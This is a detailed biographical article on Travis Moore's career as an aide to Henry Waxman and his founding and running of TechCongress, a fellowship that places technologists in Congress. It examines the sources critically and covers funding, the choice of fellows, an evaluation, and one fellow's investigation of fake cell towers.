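# Travis Moore: from Henry Waxman's congressional staff to founding TechCongress

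## Six years on Henry Waxman's staff

Travis Moore is a former congressional aide who in 2015 founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that places computer scientists, engineers and other technologists in U.S. congressional offices for about a year. Before that, he worked for roughly six years for Henry Waxman, a Democratic representative from Los Angeles, ending as his legislative director. His career is of interest mainly because it led him to argue that most aides who advise members of Congress on technology lack the training to judge it and end up relying on lobbyists. Much of the evidence for that argument is Moore's own account of his years as an aide.

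Waxman sat in the House from January 1975 to January 2015. He chaired its Committee on Energy and Commerce in the Congress of 2009 and 2010, according to the biography in *Waxman, Henry A. (Henry Arnold), 1939-*, his entry in the archival database SNAC. The committee's work includes health, energy, the environment and telecommunications. After the Republicans won the House, Waxman became the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

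A representative's personal office is small. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Henry Waxman (D-California, 33rd)*, a compilation of official House pay data, lists 22 people in Waxman's office for July to September 2009, including two interns and three staff shared with other offices. Only five held a legislative title at any point in those three months. Aides with such titles divide the subjects among themselves, and their portfolios can be broad. In another House office, a single legislative assistant covered agriculture, taxes, energy, trade, the environment and telecommunications, according to a *Staff Listing* in the University of North Texas's web archive. The legislative director oversees this work. Before a vote, an aide reads the bill, asks around and prepares a recommendation, and the member decides how to vote.

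A congressional fellow joins a congressional office for a fixed term, usually paid by an outside organization. The American Political Science Association has run one such fellowship since 1953. Its notice *Congressional Fellowship Program Announces 2011–12 Fellows* (2011) describes political scientists, journalists, doctors and federal executives who spend nine months on congressional staffs. Fellows can make up a large part of an office's legislative team. One Los Angeles representative's *Staff Directory* from 2012 lists two fellows on a legislative team of five.

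### From an internship to legislative director

Moore's training was not technical. He has a bachelor's degree in marketing from Miami University in Ohio and a master's in contemporary European politics from the University of Bath in England, according to his Georgetown Law biography and New America's *Travis Moore*. New America, the Washington think tank that later housed TechCongress, adds that he spent most of the four years after his first degree backpacking around the world. He also worked at the United Nations Foundation and on Senator Tom Daschle's 2004 campaign.

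Moore first came to Waxman's office as an intern in 2004. In *Travis Moore's Written Testimony before Congress* (2021), he told a House committee that he got the place because "my dad, who had worked in the Senate, opened my first door," and gave this as an example of what is wrong with congressional hiring. He argued that people usually get in through family connections or campaign work, and that those without them, including many technologists, rarely get past an unpaid internship or a starting salary of $28,000. *Congressional Internships*, from Waxman's office, describes interns' duties as largely administrative, such as opening mail and helping constituents. The evidence for Moore's internship is his own account. He does not appear on LegiStorm's pay list for the last quarter of 2004, but this is weak evidence against it because LegiStorm has no data on unpaid interns.

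Moore's paid job began between April and the beginning of July 2009, early in Waxman's chairmanship. He is absent from LegiStorm's list for January to March 2009, but the July to September list shows him as a legislative assistant for the whole quarter, paid $11,250 for the three months. Travel filings in Capital News Service's *Congressional Travel Explorer* show him in the office in May 2012 and November 2013. Waxman's term ended on 3 January 2015, so the "six years" in Moore's biographies amount to a little over five and a half on the payroll. The six years may include the internship, or time on a committee's staff, which these pay lists leave out.

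In October 2015, Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* reported that Moore was legislative director for Waxman's final two years, which dates his promotion to about the start of 2013. An interview from earlier in 2015, Daily Herald's *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill*, describes him as "a legislative and operations director" for all six years, but the 2009 pay record rules that out. Besides technology, he helped guide Waxman's work on health care and the environment, according to New America's biography.

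### The 2013 cybersecurity vote

The story Moore told the House committee in 2021 dates from his first months as legislative director. On 18 April 2013 the House voted on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), sponsored by Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, and Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat. A company under attack learns details that would help others defend themselves, such as where the attack comes from and what code it uses, but it may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. CISPA offered liability protection to companies that shared such information with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Passes Cybersecurity Bill After Adding Privacy Amendments* (2013). The director of national intelligence would also set up procedures for intelligence agencies to share threat information with certified companies.

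Rogers told the House that Americans were already losing their jobs because of Chinese theft of trade secrets. The bill's opponents objected on privacy grounds. The White House had threatened two days earlier to veto it because it failed to safeguard privacy and civil liberties, according to *Dangerous Cybersecurity Bill Passes House* (2013), a statement from Free Press, which campaigned against the bill.

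Moore had to recommend a vote, but by his account he got stuck on two technical questions: what personally identifiable information is, and what it would mean for the Department of Homeland Security or a private company to anonymise data.

Both questions were central to the dispute. Suppose a company hands over a fraudulent email that tried to steal its customers' passwords. Defenders need the address of the attacker's website, but the email also contains the recipients' names and perhaps some of their correspondence. Someone has to decide which parts are personal, and whether the company removes them before sending the email or the government does so afterwards. Deleting the names may not be enough, because an internet address or a pattern of log-in times can identify a person when compared with other records. An aide has to understand how well this removal works to judge how much personal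 information the bill would expose. The choice of recipient was also unsettled. The Congressional Record's *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (2013) shows that, on the day of the vote, members modified an amendment to replace "Federal Government" at one point in the bill with designated parts of the Homeland Security and Justice departments.

Moore looked for someone on the congressional staff who could explain these things, found nobody, and asked a tech company's lobbyist. Asking a lobbyist is ordinary practice, and lobbyists often know their subject well. But this bill dealt with companies' legal exposure, so the lobbyist's employer may well have had a stake in the answer, and Moore had no good way to check what he heard. Waxman also had more staff to call on than most members because, as ranking member of Energy and Commerce, he could use the committee's Democratic staff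 as well as his own office. Still, Moore was one busy aide, and there may have been people in the building whom he did not know to ask.

The Congressional Record lists Waxman among the nays on the bill, which passed by 288 to 127. Earlier that day he had supported three amendments, one of which passed by 409 to 5, and a failed motion to add a ban on employers demanding workers' social media passwords without a court order. Moore called the vote on the bill a tough one, which fits the close split among Democrats in ProPublica's *House Vote 117*, with 92 for and 98 against. Waxman's office had already faced the issue the year before, when the House passed a version by 248 to 168, as The Next Web's *CISPA passes the House 288 to 127* (2013) noted.

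In his testimony, Moore does not name the lobbyist or the company, or say what the advice was, so it is unclear whether the conversation changed his recommendation, let alone Waxman's vote. The story is evidence that Moore depended on an outside party, but not that this led to a bad decision.

### Other accounts of the motive

Moore has given different explanations at other times. In the Daily Herald interview, he described a meeting at which a staffer asked whether Congress could create more spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that phones, broadcasters and the military share. Moore thought the staffer didn't know that spectrum is "a fixed, physical thing". That may be right, though a similar question would be sensible, because Congress can make more spectrum available to phone companies by moving other users off it. In the same interview, he said that he had sometimes felt unable to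 make an informed judgment himself. He also paraphrased, from memory, a 2013 Ford Foundation report's claim that many policymakers are at the mercy of lobbyists because they know too little to judge the advice they get.

A few months later Roll Call named surveillance by the National Security Agency as the trigger. When the subject became a top issue on Capitol Hill, Moore realised that neither he nor anyone else in Congress understood the technology. The major controversy over the agency began in June 2013, about seven weeks after the CISPA vote, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks.

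These accounts do not contradict one another. CISPA and the surveillance debate fell within the same few months of the same job, both concerned what the government could learn from private data, and an aide could easily have felt lost in both. The spectrum remark illustrates other people's ignorance and is not presented as the moment of decision. But the accounts do weaken the idea of a single founding incident. Neither 2015 article mentions CISPA, although the vote was then only two years old, and the 2021 testimony presents it as the reason for TechCongress. Emerson Collective's *Travis Moore*, a later profile, also replaces the tech company lobbyist with "external experts". The safest reading is that Moore ran into the same problem repeatedly and has picked whichever example suited the audience. The public record confirms the vote and its date, but Moore is the only source for the search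 and the call to the lobbyist.

### How many staff had technical training

Moore's experience in one office doesn't show what Congress as a whole was like, but in his 2021 testimony he said that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had "backgrounds and training in technology". That is fewer than one for every 26 members of the House and Senate.

Moore called the figure his best estimate and gave no method. It depends heavily on definitions, such as whether an engineering degree counts if its holder has since spent ten years in politics, and whether the 3,500 includes committee aides. Moore also ran TechCongress, which supplied the kind of staff he said were missing, so he had a reason to notice the shortage more than the exceptions. But by 2021 Congress had hired a number of former TechCongress fellows, and if his twenty includes them, the number in Waxman's day was probably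 lower.

Moore's earlier descriptions are less precise. The Daily Herald reported that he met "just a handful" of staffers with backgrounds in computer science or engineering in six years, which is consistent with his later estimate. Roll Call's version, in which nobody in Congress understood the surveillance technology, is too strong to fit with even a handful of such staffers. All of these figures come from Moore, so they are not independent counts.

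Job titles give a rough independent check. A Congressional Research Service report, *Staff Pay Levels for Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2009-2013*, covers 13 typical positions, from caseworker to chief of staff, and none is technical. Waxman's office had no technical job titles in the summer of 2009 either. The closest title in its older records is "computer management assistant", held by someone who earned $750 in the last quarter of 2004. Titles don't show what a legislative assistant studied at university, so the number with technical training could be twenty or two hundred. They do support the weaker claim that House offices generally did not hire people for technical knowledge.

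### Training, a conference and Legisletters

Moore also started several projects to improve how congressional offices work. The Democratic Academy Fellowship taught digital communications, and the "Dem Confab" was a conference for more than 150 senior Democratic aides from both chambers. He ran strategic planning workshops for over 100 staff and ten members' offices. These details come from the Federalist Society's *Travis Moore*, a speaker's biography of the kind the society says speakers usually write themselves, and TechCongress' *Team* page has nearly identical text. Neither page gives dates, but the projects probably date from the Waxman years, since the fellowship and the conference were for Democrats.

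Both biographies call the training programme the first of its kind in Congress and the Confab the first congressional staff conference. Those claims are Moore's own. New America's shorter biography broadens the second claim by dropping the word "Democratic", crediting him with Congress's first staff conference even though the Confab was a meeting of one party's senior aides.

Moore's Legisletters project is better documented. Members of Congress constantly write to federal agencies to ask for a new rule, a different reading of an old one, or an investigation. According to the project's page at GovLab, a research group at New York University, there was no easy way to find out which members had written to which agencies, or with what result. Moore wrote about the problem in October 2014, while still working for Waxman. He then developed the idea in a GovLab course led by Beth Noveck, a former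 deputy chief technology officer of the United States.

GovLab launched a test version in June 2015, which Daniel Schuman announced on June 10 in *Legisletters* (2015), a post for the Congressional Data Coalition. The program searched House and Senate websites for documents that looked like letters to agencies, identified each one's sender and date, and made the text searchable. An office could use it to find allies on an issue, or to recover its own past letters after the staff who wrote them had left. It could find only what members had chosen to post, often as PDF files that software reads badly. Schuman credited Moore and Andrew Miller with the idea and John Krauss at GovLab with building it. Schuman had advised on the project, so he was not a detached observer, but his post confirms Moore's role in an account other than Moore's own.

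In August 2015 Moore gave Legisletters yet another role, writing in TechCongress' *My Origin Story* that it was what first made him want to devote himself to TechCongress. This doesn't quite fit the CISPA story, because Legisletters organised information that Congress already produced and would not have helped an aide who needed to know what anonymised data was. Moore explained in the post that TechCongress was about more than a fellowship, and that such tools were part of the larger job of modernising Congress. By then Waxman had retired and Moore had moved to California to get the fellowship started.

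## Leaving Congress and starting TechCongress, 2015 to 2016

Moore had wanted to leave Congress before Waxman's retirement gave him the opportunity. In *Help Me Launch TechCongress!* (2015), his appeal on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, he wrote that the 2013 government shutdown made him ashamed of where he worked, and that he vowed to leave and never come back. He later decided that giving up on Congress would not fix it. Aides who leave often go into lobbying or corporate government affairs. In the Bertelsmann Foundation's *BFF Spotlight*, an interview from early 2024, Moore blamed this on habit and money and said he "had to start a nonprofit to continue public interest work."

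Waxman left office on 2 January 2015 and Moore had his proposal by 3 January, according to TechCongress' *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out*, an excerpt from the news site FedScoop. Waxman's term actually ran until 3 January, so this account is slightly inaccurate. Moore had presumably worked out much of the plan while still an aide. In October 2015, he said in FedScoop's *TechCongress fellowship will station tech experts in congressional offices* that he had spent the past year thinking about Congress's failure to modernise.

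Moore told the Bertelsmann Foundation that TechCongress's tenth anniversary would fall in January 2025, which puts its start in January 2015. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), he said that TechCongress was founded in 2015 and its first fellows started at the beginning of 2016. For most of 2015, it was still a plan that Moore was working on alone. He later called founding it alone his biggest mistake, in a profile for TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics.

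### The move to San Francisco

Roll Call reported that Moore moved to California in March 2015 to be closer to tech groups and companies. He does not appear to have taken a job at a technology company. New America's biography lists no such job, and in his profile for TheBridge he listed Waxman's office as his past job and TechCongress as his current one. He wrote that spring that he had been working on TechCongress since January, apart from a short break in February.

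Moore wrote in TechCongress' *What We Learned* that the hardest parts of starting the organization were learning to run a startup and getting to know the tech community, and that he found both easier in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Washington.

He learned partly through accelerators, short courses that help founders turn an idea into a working organization. In the 2024 interview he credited two accelerators, which he did not name, with making it possible to "launch and grow TechCongress". They were almost certainly Kick and CivicX, the two he mentioned in his writing at the time. Kick was a six-week, $2,400 course in San Francisco. Applicants had to raise the tuition through crowdfunding, so donors in effect decided who got in, according to Fledge's *Kick the inclusive incubator*, which describes an earlier, eight-week edition. Participants made weekly plans, reported progress to one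 another and studied books on testing a business idea cheaply.

CivicX was a three-month programme run by Points of Light, a nonprofit founded by George H. W. Bush. Moore joined in April 2016, as he recounted in TechCongress' *Lessons from the CivicX Accelerator*. The first fellows were already at work by then, so the programme could have helped TechCongress grow but not get started.

Moore also told the Bertelsmann Foundation that he could join these programmes only because he lived in San Francisco. This is probably an overstatement, since CivicX took startups from around the country and spent its first week in Atlanta, and Kick at one point ran in 14 cities, according to The New School's *Apply to Kick NYC*. Living among founders who treated accelerators as the normal first step may have mattered more than being near the programmes.

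### The first $25,000

By late spring 2015, Moore had spent about $12,000 on the project, mostly on living and office costs. His first outside money was a $5,000 "flash grant" from the Shuttleworth Foundation, which he announced in TechCongress' *Shuttleworth Funded*. The foundation lets its fellows nominate people for these grants, and Seamus Kraft, who ran the OpenGov Foundation, nominated Moore. Moore only had to publish how he used the money and display Shuttleworth's logo for six months. He expected the grant to last about seven weeks.

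Moore asked for another $5,000 through the crowdfunding campaign. Nearly half was for Kick's tuition, and the rest was for a conference, a desk in a shared office and small costs such as a new power cord for his laptop. The campaign had raised $7,790 from 113 people by 2 July and ended with $8,080 from 119, an average of $68 each. In TechCongress' *2020 applications open* (2019), Moore wrote that he launched it on 1 July 2015. When thanking the donors, TechCongress dates the campaign to June, which fits better with how much it had raised by 2 July.

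With Moore's savings, these sums total about $25,000. In the 2019 post, he added that the crowdfunding paid for a trip to New York, where he met "our first big funder", whom he did not name.

### What the fellowship copied

Moore's main model was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship, which places doctors, nurses and other health experts in Congress. In his TechCongress post on CivicX, he recalled that three of the fifteen staff on the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee had worked in medicine when it worked on the Affordable Care Act, which he credited partly to such fellowships. Some fellows stay in government and others go home knowing how Congress works, so over the years a profession gains more people who can advise on laws. Moore told FedScoop that the committees that handled technology had nothing similar. He told the IAPP, the privacy professionals'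 association, "Ok, we want to replicate this for technology" (*TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech legislative communities*).

Moore also cited the executive branch as evidence that technologists would leave industry for public work. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme brought people from industry into federal agencies for limited terms. 18F, a unit of the General Services Administration, and the US Digital Service, based in the White House, recruited engineers and designers to build and repair government websites and software. Another of his examples was a fellowship from Mozilla and the Ford Foundation that had drawn 550 applications for six places, according to the Daily Herald.

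Moore described a TechCongress fellow's work as research, reports and questions for hearings, which is much closer to what a health policy fellow does than to building software. So he modeled the job on the health policy fellowships and took the recruiting pitch from the White House.

Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. Reviving it would have required Congress to fund it every year, while a privately funded fellowship needed only a donor and a congressional office willing to host a fellow.

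### Moore's argument in 2015

Moore's case for TechCongress began with congressional aides' reliance on lobbyists. In the July interview in the Daily Herald, he said tech companies and advocacy groups had told him they spent a huge amount of time teaching congressional staff how technology works. In the pitch he practised at CivicX in 2016, he said he had found just five people with formal technical training among 15,000 working in Congress. He was counting only people he had come across, so the true number was probably higher.

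A fellow's advice can also be biased. Roll Call reported that Moore expected most fellows to return to the tech industry. A fellow who hopes to return to an employer may be less critical of it. Still, a fellow works for the member of Congress for months and a nonprofit pays the salary, so the conflict of interest is weaker than a lobbyist's.

Moore also argued that such a small programme could matter because one or two members could try out a technologist without anyone's permission, and others would copy them if it worked. "Congress is 535 small businesses," he said, meaning that each member runs an office as flexibly or as bureaucratically as he or she likes. This independence is a good reason to expect the first placements to be easy, but a weaker reason to expect the idea to spread, since no office has to follow another's example and an office's habits can disappear when its member retires,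 as Waxman had just done.

Moore also thought that Congress, unlike the executive branch, lacked technologists partly because nobody had tried to recruit them. The fellowship could test that explanation directly.

### New America and the seed money

Funding for the first class of fellows came through on 23 September 2015, according to TechCongress' *Recruitment*. On 1 October Moore announced the fellowship with the Open Technology Institute, New America's technology policy group. The institute had absorbed the programme and would pay for it with donations from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech fellows to embed with Congress* (2015).

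In this arrangement, called incubation, an established organization houses a new project until it can stand alone. New America could receive large grants for TechCongress, and it had a Washington office where the fellows could meet people. It also had specialists in cybersecurity and political reform to introduce them to, and a New America fellow helped Moore rewrite the application form. Moore was still TechCongress's only employee when it chose its first fellows. He was already preparing for TechCongress to become independent, and lawyers at Wiley Rein (2015) gave it free help applying for its own tax-exempt status. The firm's release lists Waxman as a member of TechCongress's board.

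The Open Technology Institute was an odd host for a programme meant to give Congress disinterested advice. It campaigned on bills before Congress and strongly opposed a cybersecurity bill in 2015, and its *Year in Review 2015* lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Comcast among its funders. There is no sign that company money paid for the fellows, though Hoffman had made his fortune in the technology industry.

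Hoffman's role as a seed donor is well established, but the announcements give no amount. The Ford Foundation's role is less clear. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile that relies on TechCongress's own website, credits the initial money to Hoffman and "the Ford Foundation's NetGain Partnership". NetGain was a partnership of five foundations, including Ford. The NetGain grant on record from this period came from another member, the Knight Foundation. Bracken (2016), writing for the foundation, announced it in February, after the fellows had arrived, as $250,000 to New America to support the launch. After the first year, Moore thanked Ford by name for helping to pay for his first hire. Most likely, "Ford seed money" means money from the partnership, although Ford may also have given something earlier.

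### Choosing the first class

The first fellows would serve from January to September 2016 for $52,500 plus relocation costs. That is equivalent to $70,000 a year, well above the $45,000 annual rate that Waxman's office paid Moore in 2009. The next class received $70,000 for a full year, according to TechCongress, so the rate of pay did not change. Fellows chose their own placement with a member, a committee or a support agency such as the Congressional Research Service, but they interviewed with offices after an orientation and needed the office's agreement.

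Moore had three and a half weeks to find applicants. He expected news of the program to reach white, male and mostly liberal technologists without his help, so he aimed just over half of his outreach at other groups, including women, veterans and conservatives. Reaching conservatives mattered because Moore's contacts were largely Democratic, and InfluenceWatch has since cited his background to dispute TechCongress's claim to be nonpartisan. In total, 213 people applied, about half of them on the last day. Moore credited the outreach for the 43% of applicants who were minority candidates, though he had no earlier round to compare with. Roughly three-quarters of applicants lived in Washington or the Bay Area, where Moore had also lived.

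Moore wrote in TechCongress' *Selections* that a selection board then had less than three weeks to choose among the applicants. Reviewers read the essays without names to reduce unconscious bias, but could not find a way to remove names from résumés sent as PDFs. Ten finalists each had a 45-minute interview with a standard set of questions.

In October, the Open Technology Institute's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2015) called for "three great tech-oriented thinkers". On 20 January 2016, New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) named two, JC Cannon and John Costello. Moore wrote that TechCongress was "only able to choose two" but did not explain why. Money is a plausible reason, since New America was still waiting to confirm other donors. Moore's original plan, in his crowdfunding appeal, had also been for two fellows.

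In July Moore had described his ideal fellow as someone coming out of a graduate programme in engineering or computer science, perhaps with no work experience. The two fellows he got, Cannon and Costello, were further into their careers. Cannon had a mathematics degree and had spent 16 years at Microsoft, 12 of them working on privacy. Costello had researched Chinese cyber warfare at a defence contractor. Both had served in the Navy. New America's announcement lists no engineering or computer science degree for Costello, so it is unclear whether he would have counted among the staff with "formal technical training" in Moore's pitch.

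### What would count as success

In July 2015 Moore said TechCongress would have succeeded if it either had a fellow on every "A-list" committee, meaning the most powerful ones, or had proved the value of technologists so well that committees put them on staff. His crowdfunding page also set a target of 50 fellows by 2020.

The second test is much harder to meet. A fellow costs the host office almost nothing, so accepting one shows only that a committee is willing to take free help. Hiring a technologist is stronger evidence that the committee values the expertise, because it could have spent the salary on something else. TechCongress could meet the first test mainly by raising money, though it could not send fellows to particular committees because it had promised to let the fellows choose.

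By the time he finished CivicX in 2016, Moore was less sure what he was aiming for. He wrote that TechCongress was meant to persuade Congress to hire technologists, supply expertise in the meantime, and train leaders who understood both technology and government. He had not ranked these purposes, and he saw that they could lead to different organizations. TechCongress might do better to campaign for a new Office of Technology Assessment if the point was to keep Congress informed, but if the point was to train leaders, it might grow faster by placing people in other levels of government that could pay for them.

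He also cut his performance measures from eight to five. He still counted the number of fellows on A-list committees, but his "key metric" was now what fellows did after the fellowship, including where they worked and how much more they engaged with public policy. By that measure, a fellow who returned to a tech company and shaped its policies would be a success, even if no committee ever hired a technologist.

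## Running the fellowship inside New America, 2016 to 2020

Moore doubled the fellowship to four places in its second year, choosing the 2017 fellows from nearly 200 applicants, according to TechCongress' *Announcing our 2017 Congressional Innovation Fellows!* (2016). He chose six fellows from more than 150 applicants for 2018, according to TechCongress' *Announcing the 2018 class of Congressional Innovation Fellows!* (2017), and eight for 2019. Places became easier to win between 2016 and 2018, because their number tripled while applications fell from 213. They were harder to win again by 2020, when 308 people applied for six places, as Moore wrote in TechCongress' *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2019).

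In 2018 Moore added a second programme, the Congressional Innovation Scholars, for people early in their careers. The first Scholar was Katherine Pratt, a doctoral student in electrical engineering. TechCongress chose two more in 2019 from over 100 applicants, after contacting nearly 200 universities and faculty members, according to its *Announcing our 2019 Congressional Innovation Scholars* (2019). Moore told New America in January 2021 that Scholars did the same work as fellows but served three months less and received a lower stipend.

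Moore had promised 50 fellows by 2020 on his crowdfunding page. The main programme reached 26 in its first five classes. He later wrote on a New America site that TechCongress had sent 22 technologists into Congress since COVID-19 hit. With those and the three early Scholars, the total is at most 51, since some of the 22 may belong to the class that arrived in January 2020 or to the one that followed a year later. So he came close to the target, but only by counting shorter and more junior placements.

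TechCongress also began to use the word "technologist" more loosely. The 2019 class included Eric Mill, who had overseen the government's Login.gov sign-in service, but also a former Green Beret who had started a company and a former chief of staff to Condoleezza Rice. When Moore introduced them in TechCongress' *Announcing our 2019 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2018), he wrote that, by his latest count, seven of 3,500 legislative staff had "any formal technical training". Some of his fellows might not have met that standard. By 2021, technical ability was only one of his four criteria for choosing fellows. The others were explaining technology to laypeople, working in a team, and having a plan for using the fellowship to change their careers.

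### Orientation and placement

TechCongress' *Three in the Senate, one in the House* (2017) describes the two-week orientation that began the 2017 class's fellowship. Waxman gave his predictions for the new Congress, and the fellows met staff from both parties. Moore had cut back the sessions on technology policy after the first year and given more time to learning how Congress works, including walking its hallways.

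TechCongress' *Where they're serving* (2019) reports that the 2019 fellows received nearly eight placement offers each on average. That is a lot of interest, though offices did not have to pay the fellows. Five of the eight fellows went to Democrats and three to Republicans. One joined the Republican staff of Energy and Commerce, the committee Waxman had chaired, and a 2016 fellow had worked for the Democrats on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. These placements put Moore part of the way towards his 2015 goal of a fellow on every "A-list" committee.

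### Who paid

The fellowship's early grants were small. Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2017) records a grant of $150,000 in May 2017, and the foundation gave the same amount again in October 2018. At the 2017 stipend of $70,000, each grant would have paid about two fellows for a year, with little left for other expenses.

TechCongress's first large grant was $1 million from the Knight Foundation, which announced it on 2 November 2018 in *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018). Knight expected TechCongress to grow from six fellows to 16 by 2020. The main fellowship did not reach 16 in those years, and its 2020 class was smaller than the one before. TechCongress may have met the target by counting participants in its Scholars programme, which it said it had tripled in 2020.

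The Ford Foundation (2019) approved $800,000 in August 2019 and added $250,000 in April 2020, for a total of $1.05 million over two years. Hewlett, an earlier funder, gave $250,000 in October 2019, also for two years. Grants from Knight, Ford and Hewlett between 2017 and 2020 came to $2.6 million. Reid Hoffman was still a donor in 2018, and the Democracy Fund paid for a fellowship, but neither amount is public. Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2019) described TechCongress's ultimate objective as getting Capitol Hill to hire technical staff independently, which was the harder of the two tests Moore had set himself in 2015.

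### The 2018 evaluation

Moore wanted to know what made a fellow useful. In 2018 the evaluator David Shorr interviewed ten of the twelve people who had held the main fellowship and seven senior staff who had supervised them. Four of the supervisors worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Shorr waited until the 2018 fellows were in their third month before interviewing them. Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) presents the findings.

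He asked each fellow which tools they had used to influence policy. Seven named letters from members to agencies or companies, six named preparing for hearings, and five named meetings in the office. Roundtables and internal memos were each named by three. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. Letters are quick to learn and can put pressure on an agency within weeks, while a bill can take years, so this is roughly what one would expect from twelve-month fellows. The fellows disagreed about whether letters achieve much. One thought they shamed recipients into acting, but another thought an office that really cared should legislate.

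The office meetings relate most directly to Moore's original complaint, because before the CISPA vote he had no one in the room who could tell whether a technical claim was true. Lobbyists visit congressional offices constantly, and both fellows and supervisors told Shorr that it helped to have such a person there.

The member's committee assignments were the main reason for seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow. Offices mostly wanted help with subjects they were already working on, which suggests that the fellowship deepened existing interest in technology more than it created new interest. Fellows could take on serious work within two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another admitted that he had probably made more work for his colleagues at the start, since they had to fix what he did.

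One of the fellows with the most policy experience disagreed with the programme's premise, saying it was too easy to believe that Congress just needs staff who "speak tech". This fellow attributed their own success to being "an activist more than a technologist", and thought the important skill was breaking a problem into pieces that an office could act on. Shorr partly agreed and recommended including at least one or two people with policy experience in every class, but he noted that there were too few of them to fill a whole programme. The objection is serious for Moore because, if it is right, a good generalist with a few technical contacts might do as well as an engineer, and the shortage he kept counting would matter less than he thought. Ten interviews can't settle the question, but there is some evidence against the objection, since fellows were useful in meetings with lobbyists and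 their technical knowledge seems to have been the reason.

Two fellows from the 2017 class had become permanent staff, Christopher Soghoian with Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Sunmin Kim with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii. That was a good result, since only six people had finished the fellowship by then. However, both jobs were in senators' own offices, and Moore's 2015 test was about committees. Knight's announcement called the pair the first two technologists hired in the Senate, which can be true only under a narrow definition, because the Senate has long employed its own computer staff. One supervisor offered Shorr a different theory, that politicians chase the news and would hire technical staff when the press covered technology more.

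Shorr acknowledged that he and Moore chose the questions together, and that he did not try to judge performance or look for weaknesses as an evaluator normally would. He put suggested changes to TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report. His statement that the programme's success was "clearly evident" is therefore a starting assumption more than a finding. He also did not interview offices that had turned fellows down, or compare host offices with similar ones that had no fellow. This makes the study weak evidence of how much difference fellows made, though it is good evidence of how they spent their time.

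Shorr did his interviews around the time of Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in April 2018, when many members struggled to question him about Facebook's business. A fellow who had helped prepare for the hearings told Shorr that Moore should cite them from then on. Moore did so in the Knight announcement that November and when he introduced the 2019 class.

### Christopher Soghoian and the fake cell towers

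TechCongress credited its fellows with leading the investigation into Cambridge Analytica and protecting Congress from Russian hackers, in a recruiting notice for the 2019 Scholars reproduced in NYU ITP's *Tech Congress*. These large claims are hard to check because staff work goes out under the member's name. Soghoian's work for Wyden is an exception, since some of the surviving letters have his name on them.

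Soghoian came to the fellowship from the American Civil Liberties Union, where he was principal technologist. On 17 November 2017, near the end of Soghoian's fellowship year, Wyden (2017) wrote to the Department of Homeland Security about IMSI catchers. These devices imitate a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their identity and location, and some can intercept calls and texts. Wyden asked whether the department had seen foreign IMSI catchers around Washington and could detect them. The letter lists Soghoian as the contact.

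The Department of Homeland Security (2018) answered in March that it had observed activity in the area that "appears to be consistent with" such devices, but had not validated that activity or traced it to anyone. The Associated Press believed this was the government's first public acknowledgement of the devices in Washington, according to WGBH's *Feds Say They've Detected Apparent Rogue Spy Devices in D.C* (2018).

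In April, Senators Cory Gardner, Rand Paul and Edward Markey joined Wyden in a letter asking the department to release slides from a presentation on the subject (Wyden, Gardner and colleagues, 2018). Gardner and Paul, both Republicans, each had a TechCongress fellow at the time. Moore has argued that fellows work together across party lines because they train together. The joint letter may be an example, though nothing in it shows who arranged it.

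Wyden then held up the nomination of Christopher Krebs, the official responsible, to press the department to release the slides. Krebs still refused, but his reply of 22 May added that the department had run sensors around Washington from January to November 2017 and picked up suspicious activity near sites including the White House (Department of Homeland Security, 2018). Other agencies had investigated, and Krebs understood that some signals came from legitimate towers.

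In his January 2021 interview, Moore said a fellow "revealed that foreign intelligence services were setting up fake cell towers" across the street from the White House and spying on officials. The documents support a weaker claim. The department detected the signals with its own sensors, which it had switched on ten months before Wyden wrote, and it did not blame a foreign government. In September 2019, former officials anonymously told Politico that the FBI and other agencies were confident Israel had planted the devices, which Israel denied (Lippman, 2019, *Israel accused of planting mysterious spy devices near the White House*).

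Soghoian can fairly claim a leading part in getting the government to admit publicly to something it had kept quiet. That is an achievement for a congressional office, and it took someone who knew which questions to ask. But he had worked on surveillance for years before he met Moore, so his success is weak evidence of what a typical engineer could do in the same job.

### A defence fellowship and a digital service

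Moore also credits two fellows with getting Congress to copy the idea. The defence act for 2020 set up the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which places people with science and engineering degrees in the Defense Department and in Congress for a year. Moore told a House committee in 2021 that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote the provision and modelled it on TechCongress. His account is plausible, since one of his 2019 fellows, Aaron Barruga, worked for Cotton on technology and national security that year. Handshake's *Technology and National Security Fellowship* (2020), a recruiting advertisement, instead names the Presidential Innovation Fellowship as the model. Moore had also borrowed from that programme, so both accounts may be partly right.

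The National Security Innovation Network (NSIN), a Defense Department office, ran the fellowship. Only one of the six fellows in its first class went to Congress, to the office of Representative Tim Ryan of Ohio (NSIN, 2020). For 2022, the network made nine offers to 61 applicants. The six fellows profiled in NSIN (2022) were all at defence bodies, several of them at research laboratories or training commands. Moore said in January 2021 that the programme was bringing in 20 to 30 graduates. That may have been the plan for that year's class, but it is well above the numbers for the other two. The network was still recruiting in mid-2022 for a class that would start in January 2023, according to Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). It is unclear whether the fellowship continued after that.

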